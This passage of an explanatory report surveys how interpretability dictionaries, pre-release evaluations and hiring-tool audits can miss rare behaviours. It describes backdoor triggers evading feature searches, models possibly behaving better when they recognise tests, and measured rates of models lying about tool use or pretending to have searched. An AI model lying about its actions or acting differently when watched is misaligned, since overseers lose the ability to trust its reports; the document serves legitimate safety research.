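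The researchers scored each description by how well another language model could use it to predict whether the feature would be active on new examples. This description scored 0.97 out of 1. The description of a feature active on 99.3% of tokens scored only 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Across the dictionary, they saw no correlation between how often a feature fired and how well its description scored.

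The score of 0.97 is based on few examples, because the researchers had to divide the 159 tokens between writing the description and testing it. The feature is far from dead by the usual tests, since it fires about once in 3,100 tokens of radiology data, but on ordinary web text it might well go 10 million tokens without firing. So whether a feature looks dead depends on the kind of text as well as the amount.

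The automated descriptions also have a minimum-support cutoff. The program needs examples in which a feature is active and examples in which it is not. It could not collect these for 85 of the 16,384 features, presumably because most of the 85 fired too rarely, so those features have no description to search.

### Reviving dead features

Many developers add an auxiliary loss to give dead features a training signal. The autoencoder first reconstructs the activations with its live features, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. The strongest of the dead features then produce an estimate ê of that error, and training also minimizes

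‖e − ê‖².

On one layer of ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that an auxiliary loss reduced the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%, while subtracting the average kept it near zero. In the worst models, the share stayed at 75% or higher even with the auxiliary loss. The loss hardly helps features whose input is always negative, because they contribute nothing to ê, its estimate of the reconstruction error.

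The auxiliary loss could also damage working features. With a window of 100,000 tokens, a feature that fires once in a million tokens will count as dead most of the time. Training may then keep pushing it towards errors that are common in the data and away from the rare concept it had learned.

### Training on a chosen subject

Another approach is to train on text where the concept is more common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start with a small set of examples on a subject, retrieve similar text from a large collection, and continue training a general autoencoder on it. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text.

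To measure coverage, the researchers listed the ten tokens each feature promotes most strongly in the model's output, then counted how many of the tokens used in physics papers appeared in at least one list. The specialized autoencoder covered many more of the rare tokens than one trained further on general text.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried tilted empirical risk minimization, which gives more weight to examples that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Instead of the average of the losses L₁ to L_N, training minimizes

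(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ e^(tLᵢ)],

where t is the tilt. Near t = 0, this is the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The average is 1.9, but the tilted loss is 7.7 for t = 1 and 9.8 for t = 10. With t = 1, the worst example already determines 99.9% of the training signal, compared with 10% under ordinary training.

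In a tiny model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics test, it shifted coverage further towards rare tokens. But that comparison set each autoencoder's total coverage to 1, so it shows that rare tokens made up a larger share of the coverage, not necessarily that more of them were covered. Tilting also gives extra weight to examples that have a high loss because they are garbled.

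The paper's best-known result comes from specialized autoencoders without tilting. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then switched off features that carried information about gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the lowest-scoring of these four groups, which was 24.4% before any features were switched off.

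| | General autoencoder | Specialized autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full dictionary, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth of the dictionary | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionary, specialization added 12.5 percentage points before the researchers retrained the classifier, but only half a point afterward. The advantage was much larger with the reduced dictionary, which fits the idea that specialization matters most when the dictionary has few places. Part of that advantage may come from extra training of any kind, because the researchers didn't train the general dictionary further after reducing it.

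The experiment provides little evidence about rare concepts. Gender is common in biographies, and although male nurses were missing from the classifier's training data, they may have been present in the autoencoder's. The researchers also used balanced data to choose which features to switch off, and a developer with this problem might not have such data.

### Compensating for low frequency

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly rare features are learned. In ordinary gradient descent, a feature's direction changes only when the feature is active, so its average rate of learning is proportional to its frequency. A feature active on one token in a million therefore takes 10,000 times as long to correct the same fraction of its error as a feature active on one token in 100. Adam, the training method that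 most developers use, narrows the gap, but in the paper's simplified analysis the rarer feature still takes at least 100 times as long (the square root of 10,000).

Their method, BeFOND, divides out the effect of frequency. They prove that all features then learn at the same rate if the method's estimates of how often features are active, separately and together, match the data. BeFOND also works out which features are active in several steps, so a feature can weaken if another already explains the same evidence.

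On the artificial data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, BeFOND detected the least frequent quarter of features better than every method it was compared with. These features are rare only by the standards of that dataset, where every true feature occurs at least once in about 2,000 samples.

Vafaii and colleagues also tested BeFOND on Google's Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, using dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. One test measured whether changing a feature altered the intended attribute without altering others. BeFOND scored 0.827, and the best conventional autoencoder with the same amount of training scored 0.748. When a classifier could use only one feature, average accuracy over 113 tasks was 78.9% with BeFOND and 77.4% with the best of the others. BeFOND reached the accuracy of Google's autoencoders after about 6 million tokens of training, while Google's were trained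 on 8 billion.

These averages do not separate rare concepts from common ones. The method also takes more compute because it repeats calculations for each token, and it can only speed up learning from examples in the data. The full training run used 50 million tokens, so a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have a 61% chance of never appearing in it.

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but it may make the features less reliable. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders for image models on pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was plain or striped. Larger dictionaries matched more of the human-labelled attributes, but the matching features often responded less consistently when only the matched attribute changed. Medium-sized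 dictionaries gave the best balance. BeFOND's scores on Gemma kept improving with size, so the problem may depend on the training method or the kind of model.

### What could a search for dangerous behaviour miss?

Deleting a feature from the dictionary does not change the model, and it changes the autoencoder's output only on text where the feature is active, because an inactive feature contributes zero. For research on ordinary text, removing dead features therefore saves memory with no downside.

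Deleting rare features can do harm on unusual inputs. Suppose a model has a hidden backdoor and one feature detects the phrase that triggers it. If the feature fires once in 100 million tokens, a 10-million-token test would mark it as dead 90% of the time. If the feature were then deleted, the trigger would show up only as a larger reconstruction error. Muhamed and colleagues note that one cannot tell from such errors which rare concept caused them.

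Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the silent features and running them on text about the danger that concerns them. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens of web text may fire thousands of times in a small set of documents about its subject. This method would miss a feature that responds only to a secret trigger phrase, because researchers would not know to include the phrase.

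Keeping every dead feature cannot recover a concept that never had a feature. Templeton and colleagues' rule suggests that a dictionary needs a billion live features to include a concept found once in a billion tokens, and the largest Claude dictionary had about 12 million. For behaviour that rare, the dictionary's limited size is probably a greater obstacle than the deletion of dead features.

A concept missing from one dictionary may still turn up in another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) cite a finding that two standard autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can share as few as 30% of their features. With autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, Song and colleagues achieved an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity varied with how often the features fired.

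Researchers who have labelled examples of a behaviour may detect it better with a simple classifier than with a dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained such classifiers directly on the activations in their artificial data, and the classifiers detected the known features with an average score of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. They tested the classifiers only on the most frequent quarter of the features, so rare ones may be harder to detect.

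## How rare a failure can an evaluation detect?

Developers can also look for dangerous behaviour directly, by running the model on test cases and checking its answers. The size of the test then acts as a cutoff, because developers will miss any failure too rare to occur in it. Newer methods cover rarer failures by replaying large numbers of real conversations, extrapolating from the riskiest test queries, or altering the model so that it fails more often and then correcting for the change. Most of these methods work only for failures that someone has already described, and all of them are reliable only for inputs like those tested and depend on a grader that can make mistakes.

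### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of uses, and a tester runs n independent tests. The chance that none of them fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

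After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 30 |
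| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a test of 100,000 conversations. One observed failure is a rate of 0.001%, but a failure must have a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, resemble real use and have a perfect grader. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 1,000 tests are 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the ten wordings of each question always succeed or fail together, the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

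### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

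They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered the categories, hypotheses and statistical tests. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they revised the forecasts using an improved simulation.

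The researchers compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covers only disallowed content, because the standard test has no prompts for the other categories. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where a category's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the standard test in 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the standard test in 16.

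Three of the standard test's six errors involved extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test could not detect a change, even though failure rates in real use changed by factors of 2.5 to 18.

The first of the three preregistered hypotheses, that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, failed. The simpler forecast assumes that every rate stays the same as with the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, because the simple forecast is hard to beat when little changes. Developers cannot know before a release which categories will change, so they cannot choose the better forecast for each one.

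The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

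At 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases, so rarity was not the problem here. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages were of the same kind, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a sampling system that differed from the one ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed it.

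The forecast for extremism is uncertain for a different reason. About 200,000 conversations were available from the previous model, and at a rate of 1.3 per 100,000, only two or three of them would involve extremism.

### What a replay can miss

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its method had a median error of a factor of 1.5 but cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Larger samples help only in proportion to their size, so a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, which is a form of stratified sampling.

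Unlike most tests, the simulation can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, because an automated audit also searches the replies for new ones. This audit has its own minimum-support cutoff. Williams and colleagues assumed that it would find any new type with at least ten cases among about 700,000 conversations. A type expected to occur 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten new types, the chance of missing any that common is at most 5%. The audit could therefore rule out new types that occur in at least 1 in 35,000 conversations, and it found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic. By the rule of three, the same sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a type nearly seven times rarer.

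The assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten cases is largely untested. The main evidence for it is a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with that model. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is only weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer or subtler behaviours.

The sample also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, API traffic, and conversations from business customers and from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A failure that occurs mainly in one of these settings could be common and still be missing from the forecast. The forecast could also miss a common failure that depends on a new ability of the model, since users of the older model had no reason to ask for it.

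Comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't reveal grading errors either. The same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses half the cases in both, the two rates will still agree. False alarms matter more as a behaviour gets rarer. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, and the grader catches it every time but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. About 10 of every 11 flagged replies will be false alarms.

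Replays are harder to recognize as tests than conventional tests are, and a larger sample would not change that. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the rule of three does not apply to its behaviour in real use.

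AI agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the responses of these tools. Another model had to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the first model could consult the original session, the code files, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

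Outside auditors lack access to OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues report that its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI data. With WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as in the other categories.

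### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if none of 1,000 test queries produces the behaviour, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others. From the pattern among the highest, evaluators can estimate the highest probability they would find among 100,000 queries.

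Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, for high scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

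The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share above a high value x is

1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β),

where μ and β set its position and width. The logarithm of the right-hand side is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument for why elicitation scores should follow this type rather than the other two, so the case for the method depends on how well its forecasts turn out.

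Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

ln(1/n) = aQ + b.

Because ln(1/n) = −ln n, this gives

Q = −(ln n + b) / a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−e^(−Q)). (The rearranged formula in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b.)

The method estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. These two values mark roughly the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000 queries. A line through just these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5, which gives the following forecasts.

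| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic, and they measured how likely four Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten.

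| | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in the chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, so even the better method gives only a rough estimate of the risk. It is still much safer than the baseline, because forecasts that are too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The baseline probably does worse because its curve depends mostly on the many ordinary queries, while the risk comes from a few unusual ones.

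The last row of the table is about how small risks add up. If each of n queries has its own elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

A forecast of this kind applies to one specified behaviour and to queries from the same source as the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trigger phrase that switches off the model's safeguards. A test with 1,000 queries would include the phrase only 2% of the time, and the scores of the other queries would contain no evidence of it. Extrapolation works only if the rarest queries are more extreme versions of those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not examine what happens when the queries change, as they may when attackers adapt to a model. Their forecasts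 also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, which is far fewer queries than the billions that widely used models receive.

Their measure of harm, the probability of one exact sentence, leaves out every harmful answer with different wording. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled each query 100 to 500 times and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error for the highest probability in that experiment was only 0.17 powers of ten. But 500 samples are too few to measure a probability much below 0.2%, so the behaviour it covered was much less rare.

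### Making failures common and correcting for it

Measuring a small elicitation probability by ordinary sampling takes a lot of computation, but the results can differ greatly from those of a single attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

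Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed. The researchers draw answers from a modified model that fails more often, then give each answer a weight to correct for the modification. If x₁ to xₖ are the k answers, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the modified model gives it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

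Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the modified model gives it 20% of the time. Among 500 answers from the modified model, about 100 will be harmful. Each is weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct value. The typical error is about 9%. If the tester instead sampled 500 answers from the original model, 95% of the time none would be harmful and the estimate would be zero. The tester would need about 1.25 million answers from the original model to reach a typical error of 9%.

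Angell and colleagues make the modified model by adding a fixed pattern to the original model's internal activity, which makes refusals less likely. If the pattern is too strong, the modified model produces answers that the original would hardly ever give, and these contribute almost nothing to the estimate. They therefore mix in some of the original model's word probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few words. They use an automatic search to choose the settings.

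The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest for such small probabilities, because at that rate the 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful answer on average, and the comparison excluded requests for which they contained none.

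An accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

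The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so most of the 70% closely resembled requests in the 30%. This is a much easier test than predicting what new users will ask.

Importance sampling requires a clear definition of the harm and a way to recognize it, so it cannot discover a behaviour that nobody has defined in advance. Another language model grades the answers, and any mistakes it makes carry over into the results. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack, and they have tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

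### When an estimate is wrong without warning

The formula is correct on average as long as the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the harmful answer comes in two forms, A and B, and the original model gives each once in 20,000 attempts. The modified model gives A 20% of the time but B only once in a million. A sample of 500 answers will almost certainly contain no B, and the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, half the true total. About once in 2,000 repetitions, B will turn up with a weight of 50 and push the estimate to about 10%, which is 1,000 times too high. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a tester who runs the procedure once will almost always get an estimate that is too low.

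Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. With N samples, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is

(1 − r) / (rN) + χ² / (rN),

where r is how often the modified model produces the event and χ² measures how unevenly it has boosted the different forms. When the modified model boosts all forms equally, χ² is zero. In the example with A and B, χ² is about 50,000, and the typical error is 22 times the true probability. But χ² is hard to measure, because the forms that contribute most to it are the ones missing from the sample. The weights of the sampled answers may all look similar when an important form is absent.

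Yang and colleagues propose Iterative Unalignment, which retrains a copy of the model to produce the rare event. Earlier methods often need examples of the event to start, and these are hard to find when it occurs once in a billion attempts. Iterative Unalignment instead trains the copy using a substitute signal that is available in every text. If the event is the appearance of a certain word, for instance, the signal is the average log-probability of that word at each position. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength according to how uneven the weights have become.

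To check their estimates, the researchers needed events whose true probability they could calculate another way. For a single token v, they generated ordinary text and added up the model's probabilities for v at every position before v first appeared:

P(v appears) = average of Σ p(v | the text so far).

This works even if v never occurs in the texts. By contrast, counting occurrences would take about 100 billion texts to measure the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

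They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. For single-token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. After training, estimates from 128 GPT-2 texts were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true values.

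These events are much rarer than those in Angell and colleagues' estimates, but they are also much simpler. A word's appearance is easy to define and provides an obvious training signal. For an agent that deletes a company's data, developers would have to invent a signal, such as the probability of a delete command. If the agent could also destroy the data in a way that the signal doesn't reward, training might make the sample even less likely to include that behavior.

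### Reaching a rare event in steps

Another strategy is to break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one in ten cases reaches the first step, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through eight steps, the final event has a one in 100 million chance of occurring. A program can estimate the probability of each step with a modest sample by discarding the cases that don't reach it, copying the rest and varying the copies slightly.

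Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this idea to a model's internal activity. They give the model random inputs, always take its most likely next token, and estimate how often that is a given target token. The true probabilities are between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The levels measure how close the target is to being the most likely token.

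Older methods that search for suitable input texts often found none for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero. Such estimates are also hard to score, because common error measures for rare events divide by the estimate or take its logarithm. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the error is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p,

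where ε is a tiny constant and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. With α at 1.5, estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low cost about the same. With α at 2, the low estimate costs almost five times as much.

Which method performed better depended on α. The new method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted more, an older method did better because it tends to overestimate rare risks. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer the older method.

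All of these tests used very small models with one to four layers. The new method also must assume a shape for the distribution of internal activity and fit it to a sample of ordinary inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail of that distribution. Inputs that produce a kind of activity absent from the sample would be an even harder problem.

### Do the samples resemble real failures?

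Testers often want to see what a rare failure looks like as well as how often it happens. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared methods for generating realistic examples. They collected one billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. They labelled every response for seven easily recognized features, such as profanity, Chinese characters or the word "goblin". From these they built 21 tasks, in which the chance of the feature ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

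For each task, a method has to produce a modified model that shows the feature at least 10% of the time. The benchmark then compares the modified model's examples with genuine ones from the original. One of its two main measures is coverage, the average over genuine examples of

ln(probability under the original / probability under the modified model),

where both probabilities are for responses that have the feature. It is zero for a perfect match and grows when the modified model neglects some of the forms that the feature takes. The other measure reverses the comparison and detects unrealistic examples.

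The simplest training method is to sample the original model until it produces enough genuine examples of a rare feature, then train a copy on them. None of the more elaborate methods from earlier research clearly beat this baseline with the same resources. One scored slightly higher on realism when given the most resources, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error. However, the baseline needs a lot of ordinary sampling, which these methods are supposed to avoid. Finding 500 examples of a feature that occurs once in 100,000 responses takes about 50 million responses.

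Methods that take less compute, such as writing a special instruction or adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, stopped improving after about 100,000 responses. On one profanity task, the baseline had a coverage error of 3.1 after 3.7 million responses, while the best instruction had an error of 25.1. An error of 25 means genuine examples are typically about 70 billion times less likely under the modified model than they should be. Adding a pattern to the internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do, produced mostly gibberish on this task. It worked better for some other features, so its success with refusals may not carry over to every kind of failure. Across the benchmark, methods with lower errors also gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates.

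Xun and colleagues gave every method only yes-or-no labels, so the results do not apply to methods that follow a graded signal, such as Iterative Unalignment. They also tested the methods on two harmful behaviours that only a language model could grade, encouraging suicide and falsely claiming to have a body. The first occurred in about one in 4,500 responses and the second in about one in 1,200, both more often than many of the text features. Every method did worse on these behaviours than on the main benchmark, partly because the responses were longer. Even with explicit instructions, the model encouraged suicide in fewer than 10% of its responses.

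## What do minimum group sizes hide in audits and usage reports?

A rare case can make it through every earlier stage and still be left out of the published results. Auditors and AI companies often report figures only for groups above a minimum size, because figures for smaller groups are unreliable and can reveal who belongs to those groups. But this minimum can also hide that a tool treats a small group badly, or that a few people are using it dangerously.

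### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. For each group of applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of the group that the tool selects, and then

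impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

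Under the four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. But they may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

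In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024) argue that this exemption undermines the purpose of the law. They work for Eticas, which sells bias audits. They list the excluded groups as American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, people of two or more races, people of "some other race", and intersectional groups, such as women of one race.

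Their census figures for New York support only part of this list. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2% of the counted population, and Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders about 0.04%. But people of two or more races make up just over 3%, so if applicants resembled the city's population, this group would fall below the cutoff only when an auditor split it by sex. Many intersectional groups, such as Black women at 11%, are far above the cutoff.

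### Is 2% a sensible cutoff?

Auditors justify the exclusions by arguing that the groups are too small for meaningful statistics. Among 10,000 applicants who matched the city's population, about 21 would be American Indian or Alaska Native and four would be Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Suppose a tool is perfectly even-handed and selects half of every group on average. A small group can still appear to fare badly by chance:

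| Applicants in the group | Chance that its ratio falls below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31% |
| 21 | 19% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,500 | practically zero |

A real problem can also go unnoticed. If the tool were half as likely to select members of the four-person group as other people, the group's ratio would still be 0.8 or higher about 26% of the time.

Small groups can also distort other groups' ratios. If the tool happens to select three of the four Pacific Islanders, their rate of 75% becomes the highest, and a group with a rate of 50% gets a ratio of 0.67. The auditor would then report a possible problem for every large group because of one or two decisions. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of published audits contain a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. They attribute this mainly to different views about which groups can serve as the comparison.

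It therefore makes sense to treat very small groups differently, but a cutoff based on share does this badly. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, an auditor is allowed to leave out a group of 1,500 because it is only 1.5% of the total, even though its ratio would be reliable. The auditor must include a group of four in an audit of 200, because four is exactly 2%.

The city lets employers who use the same tool pool their records. Pooling ten similar employers' records would give a small group about ten times as many applicants, but its share would stay the same, so the auditor could still leave it out. Auditors can also use test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined that term, so the decision is largely up to the auditor.

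The exemption covers only the impact ratio. The department still requires the published summary to give the number of applicants and the selection rate for all categories. If auditors comply, readers can calculate a missing ratio themselves and see how few people it describes.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They report that the 2% rule frequently led auditors to omit impact ratios for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants and for Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander applicants. They also cite an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which a fifth of 386 ratios from 13 audit reports had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

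Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but each report contained about 30 ratios on average, so the remaining 4% amounts to about one low ratio per report. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

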